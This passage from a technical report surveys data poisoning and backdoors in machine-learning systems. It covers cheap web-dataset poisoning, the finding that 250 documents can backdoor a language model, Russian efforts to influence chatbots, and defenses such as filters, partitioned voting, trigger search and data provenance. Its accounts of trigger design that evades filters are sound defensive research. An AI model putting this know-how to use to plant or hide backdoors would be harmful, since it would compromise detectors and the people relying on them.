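Outsiders can also poison public datasets collected from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this can be very cheap. Builders of large image collections often publish a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the addresses use domain names that have expired. Anyone who buys one of these names can choose what later users download from it.

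At 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues bought several domain names listed in each of ten datasets and served only error messages from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the attack, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker wanted.

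The other attack exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that many training datasets use. Editors usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps any false text that was live when the article was copied. Articles are copied in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when most of them would be copied. An attacker who edited each article shortly before then could get false text into an estimated 6.5% of the English snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%. The researchers made no edits, and they expect that Wikipedia's limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

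They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domain names for this purpose, and found none. A $60 attack does not require a state's resources, so a state's main advantage would be the ability to run many such attacks for years.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

A surprisingly small amount of text in a training set may be enough to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

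The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

The attack was simple, since producing gibberish is easier to learn than giving subtly wrong advice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

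### Why malware detectors are different

Buying old web addresses works against image lists because their users can't easily tell whether a picture has changed. Malware researchers usually identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if even one byte does, so a substituted file would not match. Vendors that use a scanning service also receive the file itself, not just an address. A vendor that collects clean programs from download sites could still receive a planted one, but would normally scan it before labeling it.

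Poisoning Wikipedia data depends on getting false text copied before an editor removes it. Scanning services keep the files people submit, so an attacker has no such deadline. The hard part is getting the file labeled the way the attacker wants and getting a vendor to train on it.

Labels are also the main reason that the figure of 250 documents does not apply to malware detectors. Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote both the trigger and the response that the model should learn, but a malware author supplies only the file, and antivirus engines decide the label. A language model also learns much more from a document than a detector learns from a file. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 word fragments, and the model learned to predict each one from those before it, whereas a detector typically learns one label per file.

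The type of model also matters. Decision trees often need a minimum number of examples to form a rule. Header values used as a trigger may also appear in ordinary programs, while a made-up phrase is unlikely to appear by chance. In the EMBER experiments by Severi's group, decision trees trained on data that included 1,500 files with an eight-feature trigger still detected almost a third of the malware carrying that trigger.

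The broader finding, that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, may still apply to malware detectors. To find out, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned files fixed while training detectors on larger and larger collections, up to the size a vendor uses.

Security products that use language models to read code are closer to the original experiment. A state could publish web pages or code in which a trigger phrase always comes before a reassuring assessment, and hope that developers train on them. Nobody has demonstrated this attack against a security product.

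### The Pravda network and chatbots

Russia's Pravda network is the most discussed case of a state apparently trying to influence language models through public text. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network's roughly 150 sites produce nothing original and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. An audit by the news-site rating company NewsGuard, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

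Researchers differ in how sure they are of the network's purpose. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists), the American Sunlight Project, which coined "LLM grooming" for this practice, wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab considers the intent almost certain.

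A different Russian operation provides more direct evidence of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for Kremlin-directed disinformation. One plan for Germany reported 200,000 finished web pages and set a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. European officials and researchers thought the files were genuine, and Bloomberg confirmed that 42 websites shown in them existed. The plan does not show that any AI platform learned from the articles, and contractors have reasons to exaggerate to their clients.

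Text can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The chatbot may find it in a web search while answering, or the model may have learned it in training. Most of the evidence on Pravda concerns answers from chatbots that can search, and the results vary enormously:

| Test | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Questions about false claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
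| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 questions, some broad and some very specific, put to four chatbots | 5% of 416 answers supported false claims, and 8% cited Pravda sites |
| GDI, October 2026 | Questions on topics with little mainstream coverage, put to two models | About 70% of answers on contested claims repeated contested or false ones |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues that NewsGuard used obscure questions, did not publish the full set, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In its own test, nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in answers to very specific questions that reliable media had not covered. It attributes the citations to these gaps, or "data voids", and finds little sign of successful grooming. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting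 from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately looked for such gaps, so its 70% is not an estimate of the rate for ordinary questions. It does suggest that newer models remain vulnerable when asked about topics in these gaps.

A data void and a deliberate attack can occur together. A propagandist who invents a story about an obscure laboratory also creates a topic that no reliable source has covered. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy, because a developer can block a website from a chatbot's searches but can't easily remove what the model has already learned.

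DFRLab looked for evidence of that learning in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. It found about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. One monthly release of the archive has about two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up 0.002% of it. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned them, because the training data for the one it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

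The same model did reproduce an older article almost word for word when given its first sentence. The article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, made a false claim about biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce material from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive had nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Articles from a pro-Chinese network called Glassbridge did not reach the archive because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's software does not do.

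*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) cites an experiment in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favorable to the Chinese government. But changing a model's political tone is very different from getting a detector to classify a particular malicious program as safe, and none of this work tested a security classifier.

### No confirmed case against a security classifier

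There is no publicly confirmed case of a state poisoning a security classifier in use. Hershkovitz's memorandum, which had support from Israel's cyber directorate and defense ministry, presents four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to misbehave in 2016; the attacks on Wikipedia and LAION by Carlini and colleagues, who did not poison anything; the Pravda network; and a study of dosing for the drug warfarin. None involves a security classifier. Hershkovitz concludes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". That is reasonable for chatbots, but the four cases do not establish it for malware detectors.

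One possible explanation for the lack of cases is that poisoning is hard to notice. When a backdoor makes a detector miss a malicious file, the miss looks like an ordinary error. The XZ Utils backdoor was discovered because it caused a half-second delay, and a poisoned detector might not produce even that small a sign. This explanation is weaker for attacks that cause false alarms, because customers complain about them, as they did when Microsoft's product quarantined printer software in 2013.

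Vendors may also be keeping quiet about cases they know of, since admitting that a detector was poisoned would damage trust in the product and might help other attackers. The public learned about the printer incident from Reuters two years later. Google, however, volunteered that spammers had attacked Gmail's filter.

Suppose that investigators would discover and publish one in ten real cases of poisoning by states. If there had been five cases, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 30 cases, it would be about 4%. If the one-in-ten guess is roughly right, the absence of published cases makes frequent poisoning by states unlikely, but a handful of cases could easily have gone unreported.

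The remaining explanation is that states have easier options, and known operations give this some support. The Russia-aligned users of GuardBreaker and the apparently North Korea-aligned developers of Gaslight both put text in their malware to disrupt AI analysis, which is a form of evasion. Risky Bulletin's *eScan antivirus distributes backdoor in latest supply chain attack* also describes an earlier case, in 2024, when the security company Avast caught North Korean hackers abusing the update system of eScan, an antivirus product. These cases are a biased sample, though, because evasion leaves evidence in the malware and poisoning may not.

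### Whether a state would choose to poison or to evade

The biggest advantage of evasion is that the attacker can test it in advance. An intelligence service can buy the antivirus product its target uses, install it on an isolated computer and alter the malware until the product no longer detects it. Because the computer is isolated, the vendor never sees the failed versions. This test is incomplete when the product relies on cloud models, because testing against those may require sending the file to the vendor. A later update may also detect a version that passed.

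A state attacker that poisons training data must act long before it can find out whether the attack worked. The vendor must collect the planted files, give them the labels the attacker needs, and keep enough of them for training. The resulting backdoor must then last until the operation, and the malware must get past every other layer of defense. If each of these five steps had an independent 70% chance of success, the whole attack would work about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The real chances are unknown, which makes an operation harder to plan.

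The attacker could test the trigger on the new detector, preferably with unimportant malware on an isolated machine to avoid exposing the secret tool. Even a successful result is valid only until the detector is next retrained. The attacker also cannot tell from it whether the trigger works on other vendors' products, which may have been trained on different files.

If investigators do discover the poison, the state could lose much more than it would from a failed evasion attempt, which may expose one program. Defenders can then search every file they have stored for the trigger, and the matches could connect operations that the state had kept separate. If the trigger came from a domestic software company or a public library, the discovery would also damage that source's reputation and prevent the state from using it again.

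The one major benefit of poisoning is that a reliable backdoor could protect many malicious programs from detection for as long as it lasted, much as the game strings did against Cylance's product. But Skylight found those strings without poisoning any data, and a state can look for similar weaknesses.

Evasion therefore looks like the better choice for most operations. Poisoning makes more sense for a state that already controls a large source of benign software, expects its targets to rely on one detector, and has a tool it wants to keep using for years. It also makes more sense when the aim is to discredit a program rather than hide one. An attacker who wants a rival country's software flagged as malicious doesn't risk exposing secret malware and has to fool far fewer engines.

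## Detecting and limiting poison in data and models

To keep poison out of a detector, a vendor can filter incoming files, change how the model trains, or test the finished model before release. Most of these defenses rely on an assumption about what poison looks like, and an attacker who knows that assumption can often evade the defense.

### Limiting what one contributor can add

The simplest way to filter training data is by who sent it. Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large share of a model's training data. A company can cap the number of examples it takes from each contributor, or give each further example less weight. If a contributor's nth file counts 1/n as much as the first, 6,000 files from one account count as about nine. The same files count as about 1,760 if they are spread evenly over 600 accounts, and they count in full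 if each comes from a different account.

A cap forces the attacker to use more accounts, but these are for sale. Bursztein blames such limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses. A cap is also useless against a trigger hidden in a popular software library, because the files containing it come from unconnected companies that don't know it is there.

Vendors can also limit the number or weight of very similar files. Yang and colleagues recommend this against Bi-Iocane, the attack they developed to get false labels from antivirus engines, because it depends on many slightly different versions of one program. The limit is practical because some hashes give similar files similar fingerprints. Dolejš and colleagues used one to remove near-duplicates from their dataset. But Yang and colleagues did not test the limit against their attack, and it would also affect legitimate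 programs, whose successive versions are near-copies too. It would not stop harmless files that have only a trigger in common.

### Looking for unusual files

Files with the same trigger share some feature values, which may make them stand out. Severi and colleagues tested three filters against their own malware backdoors. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random feature values and flags files that end up alone after only a few splits. Clustering identifies tight groups of similar files. The spectral signatures method, which comes from image recognition, finds the direction in which the benign files vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it.

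The table shows the results for decision trees. The attacker planted 6,000 files and changed only 17 features.

| Trigger | Filter | Planted files removed | Clean files removed | Marked malware detected, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 59% → 99% |
| Rare values | Clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 59% → 74% |
| Rare values | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 59% → 71% |
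| Blending | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83% → 84% |
| Blending | Clustering | 1,607 | 115,282 | 83% → 84% |
| Blending | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 83% → 79% |

When Severi and colleagues restricted the isolation forest to the 32 features that mattered most to the model, it found every file with a rare-value trigger and removed less than 4% of the clean benign files. When it used all the features, it found only about 1% of the planted files because thousands of irrelevant differences obscured the trigger.

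Blending triggers escaped detection because many legitimate files have similar feature values, so the planted files lie in a region that is already crowded. They make that region denser, but benign software is so varied that it has many dense regions of its own, and clustering can't easily distinguish these from the ones an attacker created.

In that test, the blending trigger was also weak, hiding only about 17% of malware from the decision trees. Utomo and colleagues found that an attacker can avoid this trade-off by putting the trigger in benign files that resemble malware. On the 2018 EMBER data, this raised a blending trigger's success rate to 86.9%, and the isolation forest found none of the planted files in any of three runs. On the newer data, another way of choosing the trigger's values had a success rate of 98.9%, and the filter found only 10.3% of the planted files, so about 1,865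 of the 2,080 would have stayed in the training set.

Against that trigger and another that used unusually high values, other filters missed most of the planted files. Clustering found 27–44% of them, and spectral signatures found 1–10%. The attack success rates were measured before filtering. Even so, a vendor should not be reassured by a filter that catches only rare-value triggers, because an attacker can run the same filter and choose a different trigger.

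### Building up a set of trusted examples

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) combines clustering with repeated training. The method assumes that the poison is a small part of the examples labeled benign. It groups these examples by their most important features and treats the largest group as clean. It then trains a model on that group and all the malware, and measures how badly the model does on each remaining group.

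Groups on which the model performs well resemble the data already accepted. The method adds the 5% of groups with the best performance, retrains the model, and repeats these steps until it has accepted 80% of the groups. Poisoned groups should stay near the bottom of the ranking, because a model that has not trained on the trigger has not learned to associate it with safety.

On botnet traffic, discarding the remaining groups cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 6.45%. The detectors scored between 86% and 97% on clean traffic, using the same combined measure as before. The low end is a serious loss, probably because some discarded groups held unusual but legitimate traffic. The vendor can instead keep these groups and replace the values of their most important features with those from trusted examples. For decision trees, this raised the range of scores to 91–95%, but up to 11% of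 attacks succeeded.

These results are for triggers made of connections copied from real botnet traffic. More of the poison escaped the defense when the attacker generated less conspicuous connections, although that attack was weaker to begin with. The method also assumes that no data labeled malicious is poisoned, so it would miss poison that makes benign software look malicious, such as the altered apps in the AndroVenom attack.

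### Comparing several models' verdicts on new files

A vendor can also test new files with several existing models and reject those on which the models disagree. Dolejš and colleagues trained three models on separate, trusted data. One used the distribution of bytes in a file, another used its text and the libraries it names, and the third used its structure. A file entered the training set only if all three models agreed.

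This filter rejected 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware. The structural model alone caught 94.2%, compared with 25.0% for the byte model and 18.4% for the text model, so the other two models added little. The attacker had inserted sections and imported functions, which are features a structural model measures. The filter might have been much weaker against other kinds of changes.

The filter kept only 84.5% of legitimate data. In a feed of 100,000 clean files and 1,000 poisoned ones, it would reject about 15,500 clean files and 956 poisoned ones. An analyst who checked the rejected files would find about one poisoned file in every 17. If the vendor discarded all the rejected files, it would probably lose many of the unusual new programs it most needs to learn about.

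The 95.6% detection rate also applies only to the most heavily altered files. Dolejš and colleagues describe the lightly altered files, which did the most damage in this study, as highly detectable too. The filter looks for malware falsely labeled benign, and ordinary harmless programs with a trigger would produce little disagreement among the three models.

A related method, Nested Training, trains many models on different parts of the data to find suspicious examples. Severi and Kratkiewicz's group says it takes a lot of computation and makes the final detector worse.

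### The filters tried against Bi-Iocane

Bi-Iocane's poison has the wrong labels, which might make it easier to find. Yang and colleagues tested six defenses against it, including five filters that each removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class. One filter used spectral signatures, one used each example's distance from the center of its class, one used the model's error on each example, and two used statistical anomalies in how a model represents the data.

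Without any defense, the attack succeeded against 92.08% of the targets on average. The strongest defense, based on the model's errors, reduced this only to 82.14%, although the rates listed for the eight detectors average 82.9%. The defense worked best on a detector that treats programs as images, where the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 55%, but it made little difference on most of the others.

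Only about 3.7% of the training data was poisoned, so a filter that ranked files well could have removed all the poison within the 5% allowance. The filters evidently ranked the files badly. Yang and colleagues explain that the poisoned files are valid programs that closely resemble normal ones, whereas the filters look for outliers or a common trigger. Dozens of near-copies with the same false label also reinforce that label during training, so the model may not treat any single copy as unusual.

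*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* describes two earlier poisoning attacks designed to get past the filter that measures distance from the center of a class.

For Bi-Iocane, checking the labels looks more promising than searching for outliers. Yang and colleagues suggest running a program in an isolated environment, or having an analyst examine it, when engines disagree about it or its label changes abruptly. Such a rule would have flagged the altered harmless programs they submitted to VirusTotal.

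### Watching how quickly the model learns each example

Some defenses work during training. A backdoor trigger is usually a simple pattern, so a model may learn the poisoned examples faster than the rest. Anti-backdoor learning, a method from image recognition, sets aside the examples that the model learns unusually fast and then trains the model to forget them.

Xin and colleagues tried this method against their own attack, which puts the trigger in benign programs altered to look malicious. On the MalConv network, the method found none of the 320 planted files. The detector's accuracy fell from 98.9% to 56.0%, and 99.9% of malware with the trigger still evaded detection. On a newer version of the network, the method found eight planted files and cut the attack's success rate to zero, but accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, presumably because the detector had started labeling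 everything malicious.

Image classifiers have done much better, even against an attacker who knows the defense. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a branch to a network to absorb whatever the network learns suspiciously early. In one test, the attacker made the poisoned images slower to learn. The defense still cut the attack's success rate from 99.99% to 0%, and it raised accuracy on ordinary images from 88.2% to 94.5%.

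The same result may well not hold for malware. Xin and colleagues' poisoned programs were hard to learn because they looked malicious but had benign labels, and the method that relied on poisoned examples being easy to learn failed completely. The decoy branch is a different method, but it starts from the same observation.

### A guarantee from splitting the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, took an approach that doesn't require the vendor to recognize poison at all. It limits how much any planted file can affect the result:

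1. A hash of each file's contents and label assigns it to one of k groups. The hash depends on nothing else, so planting one file can't move another.
2. The vendor trains k models, each on a single group.
3. When a new file needs a verdict, all k models vote and the majority wins.

A planted file enters only one group, so it affects one model and can change at most one vote. This holds only if the same group always produces the same model, so Levine and Feizi fixed the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training.

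Suppose a verdict wins by a votes to b. In the worst case, each planted file moves one vote to the other side, so p planted files change the result to a − p against b + p. If a tie would leave the verdict unchanged, it is safe as long as

p ≤ (a − b) / 2.

If a tie would reverse the verdict, it is safe as long as

p ≤ (a − b − 1) / 2.

In both cases, p is a whole number, so any fraction is rounded down.

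If 800 of 1,000 models call a program malicious and 200 call it benign, 299 planted files can at worst narrow the vote to 501 to 499, and the program is still classified as malicious. With 300 planted files, the vote can be tied. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number, and malware datasets commonly use 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. A tie then means benign, so the guarantee covers up to 299 planted files. If a vendor counts ties as malicious, it covers 300. With 301, the guarantee fails under either rule.

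Bi-Iocane's headline poisoning rate of 0.06% would be 360 files in a training set of 600,000. That is more than the guarantee covers, but the attack could still fail. If the hash scattered the 360 files at random, they would land in about 302 groups, and about 242 of those would belong to models that had voted malicious. Even if all 242 models changed their votes, the models would still vote 558 to 442 that the program is malicious.

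An attacker who knows the hash can do better by making trivial changes to each file until it falls into a useful group. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the whole system, including the hash, the training method and every other file. None of the filters offers a comparable guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the number of planted files, not their share of the data. A vote of 800 to 200 would withstand the 100 files that Bi-Iocane used for each target, but the count must include the files planted for all 60 targets.

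Yang and colleagues included Deep Partition Aggregation among the six defenses they tested, and the attack still succeeded 86.38% of the time. However, they used only five groups. Even a unanimous vote of five models withstands just two planted files, so we can infer little from this experiment about how the method would do with a thousand groups.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't work without poison. If adding the trigger to malware already fools most of the clean models, the attacker wins the vote without poisoning any training data.

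### What the guarantee costs

Each model trains on only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate than one trained on everything. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits and for small color photographs of ten kinds of object. The guarantee column gives the number of training images an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test images still certain to be classified correctly. The training times are totals for one graphics processor, calculated from the time per model.

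| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Guarantee | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |

The method works well on digits because they are easy to learn from a few examples. On photographs, the individual models become so poor that adding more of them weakens the guarantee. With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong more than half the time even without an attack.

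Malware is probably closer to the photographs. Dividing EMBER's 600,000 labeled files among 1,000 models would give each about 600. If a malware family had 100 samples, at least 900 of the models would have none of them in their training data. The vote on a new member of that family might be close, which would make the guarantee small or nonexistent. Severi and Kratkiewicz's group regards certified defenses as unusable in security products, because the defenses lower accuracy too much for vendors that need very few false positives.

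Training 1,000 small sets of decision trees might not take long, but every file on a customer's computer would then need 1,000 verdicts instead of one. Even when they all agree, k models can never withstand more than k/2 planted files. To withstand a 1% poisoning rate on EMBER (6,000 files), a vendor would need about 12,000 models, each trained on about 50 files.

There may not be much room to improve these guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee somewhat by letting the groups overlap, so that several models can use each example. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is right, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee when they use the most data-efficient learning method. The main hope for stronger guarantees would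 then be models that can learn from fewer examples.

Levine and Feizi get much better results when the attacker can change only labels, because each model can learn from all the images without their labels and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, the vote on photographs was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images. An attacker who uploads altered programs changes the files as well as the labels, so this version offers no guarantee against Bi-Iocane.

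### Checking a new model before release

Bursztein recommends comparing each newly trained model with the one it will replace. A company can run both on the same live traffic while acting only on the old model's verdicts, try the new one on a small share of users, or test it on past data. A sudden change in the verdicts is a reason to inspect the newly added training data.

Comparing each new model with the previous version should catch crude poisoning, such as a flood of spam reported as legitimate. It works less well against an attacker who shifts the model gradually, because each version is close to the one before. A company can also compare the new model with one from a year ago to make gradual shifts easier to detect, though many of the differences will by then have innocent causes. Neither comparison reveals a backdoor unless some of the traffic used to compare the models contains the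 trigger.

He also advises building a "golden dataset" of carefully checked attacks and normal content, which every model must classify correctly before release. This gives the company a fixed standard, unlike a comparison with last week's model. It could stop an attempt to make a well-known program look malicious, because the dataset can include the genuine program. For example, the test would catch AndroVenom's attack on TikTok. The dataset is unlikely to include obscure programs, though, and it can't include malware the company has never seen.

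Backdoors are designed to pass such tests, so the vendor also has to look for the trigger itself.

### Searching a model for triggers

Neural Cleanse, a well-known search method for image classifiers, looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach. If a tiny change makes the classifier label pictures of any object "cat", but the other classes require much larger changes, "cat" is probably the attacker's target. A malware detector has only two classes, so the method has little to compare.

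Spelter and colleagues at Thales developed a search that tests intrusion detection systems one feature at a time. It looks for the smallest change to that feature in attack traffic that makes the model classify most of the traffic (for example, 80%) as benign. It tries adding a fixed amount to the feature, setting it to a fixed value, and copying values from benign traffic.

This search is misleading on its own because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When the researchers planted a trigger in the number of packets per second sent back to the attacker, that feature ranked only 21st by the size of the change required, behind several harmless timing features.

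They therefore trained a reference model of the same design by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The reference model learned normal behavior from a small set of trusted data. The search then runs on both models. Let d be the difference between the smallest changes that work on each model, and r the difference between the highest success rates, each divided by the largest such difference for any feature. The feature's score is

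(d + r + √(d² + r²)) / 3.

A high score means the suspect model reacts to the feature in a way the trusted one does not. When the trigger was in connection duration, d was 1 and r was about 0.88, for a score of 1.07, well above the next feature's 0.67. The packet-rate trigger, which the simple search had ranked 21st, also came first.

The method was less successful with a trigger in the total time between returning packets. That feature scored 0.889, just behind a feature with no trigger at 0.914. Spelter and colleagues still describe the separation as clear, which overstates the result. An analyst would have had to check the top two features to find the trigger.

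An attacker who knew about the search could spread the trigger over several features, so that changing any one of them would have little effect. Spelter and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers can weaken the signal from each feature, and they report rankings only for single-feature triggers. Searching all pairs of features would be much slower, since 80 features form 3,160 pairs and EMBER's 2,351 features form about 2.8 million.

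### Repairing a model that may have a backdoor

Once a vendor knows the trigger, it can remove the training examples that contain it and retrain the model. If the original data is no longer available, the vendor can try to repair the model. Spelter and colleagues compared the network's internal activity with and without the trigger, disabled the neurons that reacted most, and briefly retrained the network on clean data. For most poisoning rates, this cut the attack success rate to between 1% and 3%, but at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, 26% of the attacks still worked.

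Xin and colleagues had much less success with a version that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It disables the parts of the network that are least active on clean files, on the theory that a backdoor uses parts the network doesn't otherwise need. Their attack's success rate fell only from 95.4% to 88.6% on MalConv, and from 21.9% to 14.9% on the newer network. Most of the difficulty in removing a backdoor may therefore lie in finding its trigger.

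They also tested STRIP, which screens files once the detector is in use. It adds various pieces of benign content to a suspicious file and checks whether the verdict changes. A strong trigger should keep the verdict unusually steady. Even when allowed to wrongly reject 5% of clean files, STRIP accepted every malicious file with the trigger.

Another repair, selective amnesia, trains a network on deliberately wrong labels until neither its original task nor the backdoor works, then retrains it on the task with clean data. Severi and Kratkiewicz's group tested it on a botnet detector. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and 10% worked better but still didn't eliminate the backdoor. *PBP* (2024) proposes a repair for malware classifiers, for defenders who can't obtain the full training data, and it too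 relies on retraining with a smaller set.

Clean data is much harder to obtain for malware detectors than for image classifiers, where almost anyone can check whether a picture shows a cat. If a defense needed ten percent of the training data to be verified as clean, analysts would have to check 60,000 programs for EMBER's labeled training set, and a vendor with 100 million training files would need ten million it could trust.

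## Tracing training data like software components

A vendor can record where a file came from and what happened to it afterwards, even if it can't tell whether the file is poisoned by examining it. This record is called the file's provenance. Software companies keep similar records for the code in their products, and some of their methods can also be used for training data.

### How software builders trace what they ship

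Most programs contain components from other companies or volunteers, and attackers can tamper with a component anywhere between its author and the customer. SLSA, a specification for software supply-chain security, lists several such attacks. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the system that assembled the company's product and added malicious code during each build. In the Codecov attack, the attackers used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the real one.

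To guard against tampering, builders start with a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components, including datasets, that went into a product. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies, compares it to a list of ingredients. Each entry gives the component's name, version and producer. This edition adds the component's license and its cryptographic hash, so buyers can check that a file is exactly the one on the list. When someone finds a flaw in a component, companies can search their lists for affected products.

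A list can be false, so builders add attestations, which are signed statements that a given party carried out a given step on given data. The in-toto framework provides a common format for attestations, and SLSA specifies what they should contain. At SLSA's Build Level 1, a record of how the software was built exists but is easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At Level 3, the service also prevents customers' build instructions from accessing its signing key, so customers can't use the key to forge a record.

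A buyer can then check the signature, confirm that the software came from the expected source code and build service, and compare hashes. These checks would have exposed the false Codecov file, because no genuine record matched it.

SLSA traces software back only as far as the source code that people wrote or reviewed. It doesn't protect buyers from a malicious producer. The XZ Utils attacker could have signed the tainted releases like any other maintainer.

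### Datasets and models as components

The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover machine learning. CycloneDX lets a dataset have its own entry, and its *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a speech model whose entry points to a separate one for its training data. Ecma International made CycloneDX 1.7 an industry standard in December 2025, as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). SPDX has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. The German government's guideline, BSI's *TR-03183-2* (2025), sets SPDX 3.0.1 and CycloneDX 1.6 as its minimum versions, so bills of materials that follow it use formats that can describe datasets.

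Voluntary guidelines from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommend ten items for each dataset's entry, including a hash, a license, the sensitivity of the data and its provenance, which covers the data's sources and how it was collected, processed and labeled. The group cautions that such a list does not by itself make the supply chain more secure, and that companies have to connect it to other security tools.

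Signatures are also spreading to models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that lists the hash of every file in a bundle and puts one signature on the whole list. The bundle can include datasets as well as the model, but support for details such as the sources of the training data was still planned for later. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), NVIDIA's and Google's model-sharing sites have adopted the format. A talk at the SciPy conference (2025) described a further goal of letting a company look up every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

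A single entry for a whole dataset is too coarse for an anti-malware vendor. If one hash covers 100 million files and someone changes one of them, the hash will no longer match, but the vendor can't tell from it which file changed. If the vendor learns that 100 of the files are poisoned, the entry won't help find them.

### Proving which data a model learned from

A signed list shows which data a vendor says it used, but the vendor or a dishonest employee might have trained the model on something else.

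Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the vendor give a trusted checker its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. A language model does unusually well on examples it has just learned from. Let L(d) be its error on example d, and L₀ its average error on examples kept out of training. The checker calculates

M(d) = L₀ − L(d).

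If the vendor is telling the truth, M(d) should jump in the copy of the model saved just after training on d. The checker can also repeat a few stretches of training and compare the results. A hash of the data determines the model's random starting point and the order of the examples, which makes it hard to invent a matching dataset afterwards. The new tests can use as little as 1.3% of the computation needed for training.

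These checks are good at showing that a vendor left out data it claimed to use. They are much weaker against secret additions, because the checker can't calculate M(d) for an example it has never seen. Repeating part of the training can expose an addition, but only if the checker picks the part that used the added data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and can't yet detect an inserted backdoor.

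*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step. For each step, it stores a hash of the data used and a compact fingerprint of the model before and after, and it links these records in a signed chain. It also repeats randomly chosen steps. An auditor can then ask whether a particular example went into training. For a language model with two billion parameters, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long.

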